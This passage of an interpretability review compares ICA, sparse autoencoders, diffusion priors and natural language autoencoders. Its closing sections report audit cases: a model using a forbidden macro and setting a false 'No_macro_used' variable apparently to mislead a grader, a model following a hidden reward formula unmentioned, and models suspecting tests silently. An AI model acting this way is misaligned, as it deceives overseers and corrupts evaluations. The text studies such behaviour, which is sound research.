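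In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using one million activations per layer. By comparison, they report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, took 4 to 16 billion training tokens per autoencoder and over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Standard ICA software often fails on language models because a few activations are extremely large and a few components never converge. Liu and Han scaled every activation to length 1, accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, and used fewer components on difficult layers. On GPT-2, the first two changes raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

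Activations were much less normally distributed along the ICA directions than along random directions, and also less than along the sparse autoencoders' decoder directions. The ICA directions were competitive with public sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts. With small and medium numbers of components, they did better on a test of whether removing one concept leaves others intact, although Baker and Li cite an audit that advises against this test. Many ICA directions matched a sparse autoencoder latent, while others had no close counterpart. A match is modest evidence that a direction corresponds to something in the network, because although the two methods use different objectives, both favour directions that respond strongly to only a few tokens. ICA also can't return more components than the activation has entries (768 for GPT-2 Small), so it can't list every feature if the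 network stores more than that in superposition.

Sparse autoencoders can have more latents than dimensions, and they rely on sparsity to make the solution unique. The easiest case is when almost every activation contains a single feature, because the activations then lie along the true feature directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution in this limit, if the dictionary is large enough and no two feature directions have a positive overlap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per activation and an unknown total number of features. It proves that the smallest set of features that explains the data can be identified, under conditions that include a cap on features per activation and at least as many activations as features.

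*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* gives conditions that are closer to practice. Reconstruction error must be low, the directions active in any two activations must be nearly perpendicular, and latents must occur in varied combinations. If two latents always appear together, for instance, the data determine only the plane their directions span, and the rotation problem remains within that plane. The paper also proves that, for some dictionaries, two autoencoders with the same dictionary can reconstruct equally well and still give the same activation different codes.

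### Is sparsity enough on real activations?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They paired latents across the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions agreed on the pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They found that 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

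The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its counterpart in another run was only 0.10.

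Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite GPT-2 results in which over 90% of latents were shared. They attribute this higher overlap to smaller dictionaries and to the L1 penalty, which also gave more overlap than TopK in their own experiments.

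Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. This rule is lenient, and in the rotation example both rotated latents would count as matches for formality. The results depended heavily on the type of autoencoder:

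| Type | Active latents | FVE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned thresholds | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The share of unstable latents in the TopK autoencoders fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

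As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions changed, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The rotation problem is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the unstable latents in GPT-2. Those latents occupy a region far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so some overlap between runs is expected.

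Two runs can learn similar dictionaries but produce different codes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, matched directions from two TopK runs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical token were the same. Allowing negative latents raised that number to about 31.

### Splitting, absorption and fragments

The latents also depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this in Gemma Scope by looking for latents that detect a word's first letter. For the letter L, a classifier using two latents did clearly better than one using a single latent, which suggests that the feature had split. For N, the second latent made little difference.

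Splitting by itself may be harmless, since "dog" and "poodle" are both reasonable categories. Absorption is worse for a monitor. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". If "lion" adds equal components along two perpendicular directions, one for the first letter and one for the word itself, a single diagonal latent has a lower L1 penalty than two latents, as with the activation (2, 2) earlier. Training therefore favours a "lion" latent that includes the first letter, and the general latent stays off for that token. With TopK, merging the two frees a place for another latent.

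The general latent still looks right when a researcher reads its strongest examples, because they all start with L. The researcher would find the missed words only by searching for words that start with L but don't activate the latent. A latent labelled "deception" could likewise fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own latent. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, so building a larger dictionary to catch more features can make the general latents less reliable.

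In images, concepts can break up for a different reason. Mencattini and colleagues reported in October 2026 that latents for objects often have holes, with different latents active on neighbouring patches of the same object. They attribute this to the assumption, mentioned earlier, that neighbouring activations are independent, which is different from assuming that latents are independent of one another. Shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the usual loss, so training doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces.

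They tested the alternative, in which neighbouring patches share part of their code, on the vision model DINOv2. With TopK, the score for matching human-labelled objects rose from 57.5 to 65.4, on a scale where a classifier trained on the labels scores 100. The fraction of variance explained fell by about 0.11 for broad patterns and 0.37 for the finest detail. So the fragments came at least partly from the autoencoder's assumptions. The new latents fit human categories better, but this doesn't establish that DINOv2 computes with them.

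### Testing whether a latent is real

In a planted test, researchers generate data from features they chose and check whether the method recovers them. This is the only test in which the right answer is known. A method that fails it under favourable conditions deserves little trust, but success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. The near-perfect recovery on artificial data in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* didn't carry over to Pythia, where nobody knows whether the activations are sums of sparse features.

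Stability across seeds can be measured on real activations. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply, so measuring stability exposed a failure that the description scores could hide. Stability is still weak evidence that a latent is real, because a method with a strong enough bias gives the same wrong answer every time. In the rotation example, the ELBO's bias toward high-variance directions would have this effect. Shared settings can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains some of the similarity other researchers found between its layers.

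Interventions come closest to testing the network itself, because they involve its later layers. Suppose that formality alone determines how much slang the studied model uses. Raising z₁ by 1 should then reduce slang. But raising the rotated latent u₁ by 1 raises formality by 0.71, so it reduces slang too, and a researcher who checked only for that effect would accept both latents. Raising u₁ also changes the topic, so a useful intervention test has to check that other behaviour stays the same. Even a precise effect may come from pushing the activation to a value that never occurs in normal use, in which case it is weak evidence of what the latent normally does.

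Removing latents on ordinary text avoids such extreme values. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a random set of stable latents or a set of unstable latents four times as large, to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the unstable ones damaged next-word prediction much less, which is good evidence that the stable latents carry most of what GPT-2 needs for typical text. But the measure is an average over tokens, so a latent that mattered greatly in one conversation in a million would also appear unimportant.

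### Does a useful description have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the network uses. On this view, it is acceptable for different autoencoders to learn different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* objects that if two autoencoders suggest different mechanisms, both can't be correct. But both can be correct if their latents are rotations of each other, since both sets then describe the same activations accurately. They conflict only if someone claims that one set contains the units the network computes with.

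The practical view is enough for finding leads. Researchers confirmed the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies in the training data, so it didn't matter whether the lead could have been described differently. Instability can even help, because each new run may produce readable latents that earlier runs missed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Someone looking for leads might prefer to keep the unstable latents too.

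The practical view fails when someone wants to claim that a feature is absent. Suppose a latent for some dangerous behaviour appears in 40% of training runs. A single run has a 60% chance of missing it, and five independent runs have about an 8% chance of all missing it. If the latent appears in only 5% of runs, that 8% rises to 77%. Latents that activate rarely are more likely to be unstable across runs, and a latent for a rare danger is meant to activate rarely. Even when the latent is in the dictionary, it may not activate on a relevant input because a narrower latent has absorbed that case.

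A claim about a whole subspace is safer because it doesn't depend on how the latents divide it. In the rotation example, the text with formality and topic both at 1.5 has a combined length of 2.1 in either version, so an alarm based on length behaves the same way in both. But the alarm doesn't show whether the topic or the formality is unusual, and in a real network the same subspace may contain harmless features as well as the dangerous one.

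## What does a diffusion model of activations add?

A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, and language models don't always store information that way. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) cites evidence that activations for the days of the week lie on a circle. A sparse autoencoder has to cover the circle with several separate latents, and the boundaries between them depend partly on the dictionary it learned. A general generative model learns which activations occur and how often, without assuming that they are sparse sums of directions.

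In February 2026, Luo and colleagues used a method called flow matching to train a diffusion model on language-model activations. They called the model a Generative Latent Prior (GLP).

### From noise to an activation

Each training step starts with a real activation x, rescaled so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The program draws a vector ε of standard normal noise and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two vectors:

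x_t = (1 − t)x + tε.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture x_t moves in a straight line from the activation x to the noise ε, with constant velocity ε − x. A network called the denoiser is trained to predict this velocity from x_t and t by minimizing the squared error. The prediction cannot be perfect because many pairs of activation and noise give the same mixture. The best prediction is the average velocity over those pairs, which equals (x_t − x̂)/t, where x̂ is the average of the activations that could have produced the mixture.

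The program generates a new activation by starting from pure noise at t = 1 and moving to t = 0 in small steps, each in the direction opposite to the predicted velocity.

Suppose an activation is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. At t = 0.5, a mixture of 0.5 probably came from +1, and the average x̂ is 0.76. A single step to t = 0 would end at 0.76, a value that never occurs. With many small steps, the denoiser makes a new prediction at each step as the noise shrinks, and the path ends at +1. Positive starting noise always leads to +1 and negative noise to −1, so the model generates both values equally often. For Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues found that about 20 steps were enough to make generated activations look much like real ones along their two main directions of variation.

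The denoisers are stacks of feedforward layers with 0.5 to 3.4 billion parameters. Each was trained on activations from the middle layer of Llama 1B or Llama 8B, collected from a billion tokens of web text.

### Where are the latents?

The noised states x_t are latent variables in the usual sense, and at t = 1 their prior is a standard normal distribution. The "encoder" is the mixing formula, which has no trainable parameters, so the information x_t carries about the activation depends on t and not on training. For a normally distributed entry, it is 2.2 nats at t = 0.1, 0.35 at t = 0.5 and zero at t = 1. Posterior collapse cannot occur because there is no encoder output for training to push towards the prior. But the noised states don't help a reader interpret the activation, because they have as many entries as the original and are harder to interpret.

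The denoiser's own units, which Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons, are more useful. They have no prior and are not strictly latents, but a researcher can interpret them like sparse autoencoder latents. They also have the uniqueness problem, because two denoisers with very different units can predict the same velocities.

Flow matching avoids calculating p(x) during training. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which uses the method for a different kind of latent, explains that training directly on the log-likelihood would require repeatedly solving the equation for the whole path. It also notes that the flow-matching loss is not the likelihood objective.

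### How good is the fit?

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures the difference between two sets' means and covariances. They compared the result with the distance for sparse autoencoder reconstructions, which start from real activations. The distance between two sets of real activations is the best score one can expect.

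| Studied model | Source of activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Second set of real activations | – | 0.22 |
| Llama 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.1 billion | 1.99 |
| Llama 1B | Smallest diffusion model | 0.5 billion | 0.68 |
| Llama 1B | Largest diffusion model | 3.3 billion | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | Second set of real activations | – | 2.60 |
| Llama 8B | Sparse autoencoder | 1.0 billion | 6.91 |
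| Llama 8B | Diffusion model | 3.4 billion | 5.93 |

The diffusion models are 3 to 33 times the size of the sparse autoencoders, and their advantage on Llama 8B is modest. The Fréchet distance also favours them in one respect. Training an autoencoder on squared error makes its reconstructions vary less than the originals, which raises the distance even if each reconstruction is close to its original. A more serious problem is that the distance depends only on means and covariances. In the example with +1 and −1, a standard normal distribution would score zero, although most of its values are close to neither number. A normal distribution fitted to Llama's activations would also score close to the best value, so a low distance doesn't show that the diffusion model has learned anything beyond means and covariances.

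The second comparison measures how much Llama's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace its real activations. Luo and colleagues mixed each activation half and half with noise, denoised it in 20 steps with the diffusion model and put the result back into Llama 8B. The base model's prediction loss rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. On the chat version, which neither method was trained on, the loss rose by 0.0860 with the diffusion model and 0.2224 with the autoencoder.

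They regard the noise as a bottleneck like the autoencoder's sparsity, but they didn't match how much information the two bottlenecks let through. A half-noised activation with 4,096 entries can carry up to about 1,400 nats about the original. With less noise it would carry more, and at t = 0 the denoiser would return the original activation and the loss would not rise. The result shows that denoised activations work well inside Llama, but not that the diffusion model summarizes an activation better than the autoencoder does, because the sparse code is a short list of latents and the noised activation is not.

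The training loss fell predictably with compute. On Llama 1B, Luo and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^−0.169,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For comparison, always predicting a velocity of zero gives a loss of about 2, and treating every entry as an independent normal variable gives 1.57. The floor of 0.52 is their estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Halving the distance to it requires C^−0.169 to halve, so compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.169), or about 60. The largest Llama 1B run used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives 0.76. Reducing the loss from there to 0.64 would take 60 times the compute, and reducing it to 0.58 would take 3,600 times.

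*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) repeated this analysis on ESM-2, a protein language model, and found a much smaller exponent of 0.056. The two exponents aren't directly comparable, because the range of compute on ESM-2 was too narrow to estimate a floor. Fitting Llama without a floor over that range gives an exponent of about 0.1.

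### Units that detect concepts

To see whether the denoiser's units correspond to recognisable concepts, Luo and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays baseball. For each task they chose the single best unit using labelled examples and measured its AUROC on new ones. They also trained probes on all the units at once. The average scores for Llama 8B were:

| Units | Best single unit | All units together |
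|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Entries of the activation | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama's own feedforward units | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Denoiser units | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The denoiser did better than the sparse autoencoder despite having fewer units to choose from (98,304 versus 131,072). But the right-hand column shows that the denoiser adds no information about these concepts. The activation already contains that information, spread over many entries, and the denoiser gathers it into one unit.

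Hinjos and Urcelay tested this explanation on proteins. On the smaller of two versions of ESM-2, single denoiser units beat single sparse autoencoder latents on 104 of 110 biological concepts. But in 94 of those 104 cases, a probe using up to 20 latents did as well as the denoiser unit. A linear combination of the sparse autoencoder's latents also predicted about three-quarters of the variance of a typical denoiser unit that had beaten the single latents.

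The units don't come with descriptions, so a researcher still has to label them. The best unit for baseball had an AUROC of 0.99, and the texts that activated it most were about baseball. The best unit for contradiction between two sentences scored only 0.74. One of the texts that activated it most said that a city famous for polishing diamonds has other attractions. This is a contrast rather than a contradiction, so someone who labelled the unit after the task would have mislabelled it.

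*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings labels into the model itself by giving the denoiser a text description along with the noised activation. To classify an activation, the method follows the flow part of the way towards noise and back under each candidate description, then picks the description with the smallest reconstruction error. These errors are hard to interpret because they differ between descriptions only because the program takes steps of finite size. If it could follow the flow exactly, it would return to the original activation and the error would be zero for every description. The method also always picks one of the candidates, even if none fits.

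### Repairing an edited activation

Testing a latent with a large edit can push the activation to a value that never occurs naturally. The output may then be nonsense even if the latent's description is right. Luo and colleagues repair such edits by mixing the edited activation with noise, usually half and half, and denoising the result with the diffusion model.

In the example with +1 and −1, suppose an edit pushes the activation to 3. Mixing in noise gives 1.5 + 0.5ε, which is positive 99.9% of the time, so denoising nearly always returns +1. The result keeps the direction of the edit but is a value that occurs naturally.

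Luo and colleagues denoised edits along 500 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder directions in Llama 8B. At a given level of fluency, the denoised outputs matched the latents' descriptions better than the outputs of ordinary edits did. Unnatural edits therefore probably explain why some latents had seemed to do something other than their descriptions suggested. Denoising also helped with edits meant to make the chat model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and with edits that made text more positive.

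Small edits can also move activations outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first entry of one with the second entry of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper reports such departures with three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstruction. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use and that pathway happens to give the expected answer.

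Returning the activation to its natural range doesn't rule out this last possibility. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models and set them to stay inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions worked only because of a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tried to identify these interventions by the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. The AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance, because the misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did. They did not test the diffusion model, but they point out that it also examines the activation only where the edit is made.

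Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They restricted each later unit to the range of values it has on natural inputs that give the same answer, and checked whether the edit still had its effect. This test identified misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of their usual ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC on the three larger models was 0.39 to 0.70.

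Denoising can also change an activation that needed no repair. In the example, a natural +1 mixed half and half with noise comes back as −1 about 16% of the time. If +1 occurs in only one activation in 10,000, it comes back as −1 about 96% of the time, because the denoiser maps almost any ambiguous mixture to the common value. A feature that affects many entries would be more likely to survive, but a researcher studying a rare behaviour should check that denoising has not removed it.

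Hinjos and Urcelay measured such a side effect by repeatedly masking and regenerating parts of proteins without any edit. Masking and regenerating alone moved both water-repelling and water-attracting proteins towards the average. With denoising added, both groups became more water-repelling, by 0.54 and 1.15 on a standard scale whose typical spread was 0.46. An experiment that uses denoising therefore needs a control that denoises the activation without editing it.

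### Mapping the shape of activation space

A diffusion model can generate and repair activations, but it doesn't directly show what shape they form. To study this shape, Raval and colleagues trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders on activations for each of several concepts, including power-seeking and self-awareness. Each decoder maps a small number of latents to a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of the activation. A small step in latent space changes these outputs more in some places than in others, so the method measures the length of a path by how much the outputs change along it. Where the decoders disagree, the method makes distances longer, so the shortest paths tend to stay near the data.

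Raval and colleagues took 500 random pairs of activations for each concept and divided the length of the shortest path by the straight-line distance between the two latent codes. The ratio was often well above 1 and varied between concepts, so they conclude that activation space is not linear.

The ratio as defined doesn't establish this, because it compares a length measured through the decoder with a distance between latents. In this reference's first toy model, x₁ = 2z and x₂ = z apart from noise. Raising z by 1 moves the decoded activation by √5, so the ratio is about 2.24 for every pair, even though the decoder traces a straight line. With two latents on different scales, the ratio would also vary from pair to pair without any curvature. Some activation spaces may well be curved, as the circle of weekdays suggests. A better test would compare the path's length with the straight-line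 distance between the decoded activations.

Raval and colleagues also propose editing activations along curves, which outperformed straight-line edits in their tests. The method uses a nonlinear form of principal component analysis rather than the autoencoders, so its success is not evidence that the autoencoders measured the geometry correctly.

### The loss as an alarm

Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual activations, since researchers have already used this loss to judge how typical an image is. Hinjos and Urcelay have come closest to testing this. As they pushed protein activations further in the water-repelling direction, the average loss rose steadily from 0.869 to 1.743. Denoising the activations once brought the loss back down to 0.944.

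So the loss responds to large artificial edits, but the reported values are averages over many activations, and an alarm has to work on single activations. Hinjos and Urcelay report no false-alarm rate and did not test unusual activations that arise naturally. The drop to 0.944 is also weak evidence that the repair worked, because the same network both made and scored the repair. When they fed the finished proteins back into ESM-2, those made with denoising were no more typical than those made without it.

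Using the loss as an alarm would also take a lot of compute. The loss for one activation depends on the random noise and on t, so a steady score requires several passes through the denoiser. For Llama 8B, each pass takes about two-fifths of the compute that Llama needs for a token. The loss is not a likelihood, so it would need its own tests as an alarm, and even an exact likelihood can be ordinary for a harmful input.

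The models of Luo and colleagues also treat every token separately, so they cannot detect an activation that is ordinary in itself but wrong for its context. If Llama began to plan a dinner party halfway through a tax return, each activation might still get a normal loss. All but one of the models cover a single layer. The exception covers all 16 layers of Llama 1B, but it fits the middle layer less well than the model specialised for that layer, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 against 0.55.

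## Can a description in English be trusted as an account of an activation?

A sparse autoencoder's latents and a diffusion model's units need labels before anyone can read them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, needs no labels because its latent is already a passage of English. But its training rewards a passage for letting a second network rebuild the activation, whether or not the passage is true. Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* but was less impressed with the results, finding that the descriptions were often plausible but left out a lot and were mostly guesses about the text around the activation.

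### Passing an activation through text

The verbaliser is a copy of the studied model with a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. The program removes the vector that would normally represent this token at the network's input and inserts the activation, scaled by a constant. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor is another copy of the studied model, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the text and nothing else, and a learned linear map plus an offset turns its last vector into an estimate of the activation. If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and z is the text, both networks train to reduce the average of

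‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

Plain copies of the studied model can't start this way, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the number of snippets as about 500,000. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions keep the style of these summaries through the rest of training, so what they mention depends partly on Claude's guesses. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public demonstration,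 therefore calls the training "mostly unsupervised".

In the main stage the two networks train together. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the real activations from the verbaliser's texts. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because backpropagation can't pass through the discrete choice of a word. For the open models, the training program samples several descriptions of the same activation, scores each by its reconstruction error and makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the better ones. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

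### Is the objective a lower bound?

Squared error does nothing to keep the text readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that it compares the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with the ones it had just after the warm start. Leaving aside a rescaling of the reward, and treating squared error as the log-likelihood of a decoder with normal noise, the verbaliser maximises

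E_q[ln p(h | z)] − β KL(q(z | h) ‖ q₀(z | h)),

where q is the verbaliser and q₀ is its warm-started version.

This objective is not a lower bound on ln p(h), although it resembles the evidence lower bound with text as the latent. The KL term in that bound compares q with a prior p(z), which cannot depend on the activation, whereas the penalty here compares q with q₀, which does. Suppose there are only two activations, equally likely, and the warm-started verbaliser already gives each its own description. If training leaves the verbaliser unchanged, the penalty is zero and the objective equals ln p(h | z). The true log-likelihood, ln p(h), is lower by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the description has also picked out one of the two activations.

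The choice of reference also affects what the verbaliser writes. With a true prior over texts, specific details would increase the penalty, just as turning on a rarely used latent does. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely kings, for example, would add 6.9 nats. Under the actual penalty, a detail adds nothing if the warm-started verbaliser would have written it anyway. The warm start encouraged such details, since Claude's instructions suggested including specific examples from the text.

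### Leads from two audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The best-supported finding concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then found evidence independent of the verbaliser: training data in which someone had translated the prompts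 into English but not the replies.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder latent contributed to an output. A latent for numbers ending in 91, active on the original problem, contributed more to the answer than a latent for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the account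 of the arithmetic but doesn't test the conclusion about deception.

The check on the descriptions is weakest in the case from Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a training task that prohibited them, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Its output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions referred to one and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. The script proves that the label was false, but not why the model wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no separate test of the motive in this transcript and turned to a simpler case in Opus 4.6. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one when the formula was present. It never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions referred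 to the reward and to a possible alignment test.

### Editing the text to steer the model

A researcher can intervene on a model by editing an NLA's description and turning it back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit", which is how the model usually finished the poem. The researchers changed rabbits to mice throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and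 some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers used the same method on the even-number case, replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions at the token that ends the reward formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. The edited words did not include "odd", so the vector was probably not just promoting a word that appeared in the text. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

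These experiments show that the reconstructor turns words into directions that the studied model responds to, but they are weaker evidence that the original description was right. If the verbaliser had invented the rabbit, the difference between the two reconstructions would still point from rabbits to mice, and adding it could still produce a mouse. A useful control would be to make the same edit to descriptions of activations where the model is not planning such a rhyme. Šekrst and Geld raise a related objection to the reward experiment. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if its prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. The state would then causally affect the choice of number, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of output.

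A stricter test replaces the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". The NLA for Haiku 3.5 was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's rhyme planning. The results may differ because the plan in Opus 4.6 matters most at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

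### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects it is being tested, and researchers can count those statements. To look for suspicions that it doesn't write down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They flagged a transcript if an automatic grader judged that any of these descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

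Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, the method flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. It also flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, in which the model never mentioned a test, and less than 1% of real claude.ai conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never openly mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the 5% threshold because the method had flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Two of 50 is a rough estimate of the noise, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

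Flagging a transcript when at least one of 50 tokens tests positive also magnifies errors. If the 3% disagreement with the hand grading were all false alarms, spread evenly across text, the method would flag 78% of all transcripts. The low rate on real conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than that on ordinary text, but they could be more common on text that merely looks like an exam. The rates also depend on how many tokens the program reads. If tokens were independent, reading 500 instead of 50 would raise a rate of 16% to 83%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

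Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and the rates were generally higher on the evaluations.
- They added a vector for being under test to the model's activations at every layer, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
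- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although some of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model follows these changes, but they don't accept that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The steering test answers part of this objection, because the vector came from prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was under test. But the verbaliser, which is a copy of Claude, could also be inferring the test itself, by recognising an exam question from an activation that represents only the question's format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think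 such an inference is less likely here than when someone asks the model afterwards whether it was being tested, because the verbaliser receives a single activation and not the whole transcript. They also point out that a model could lie when asked.

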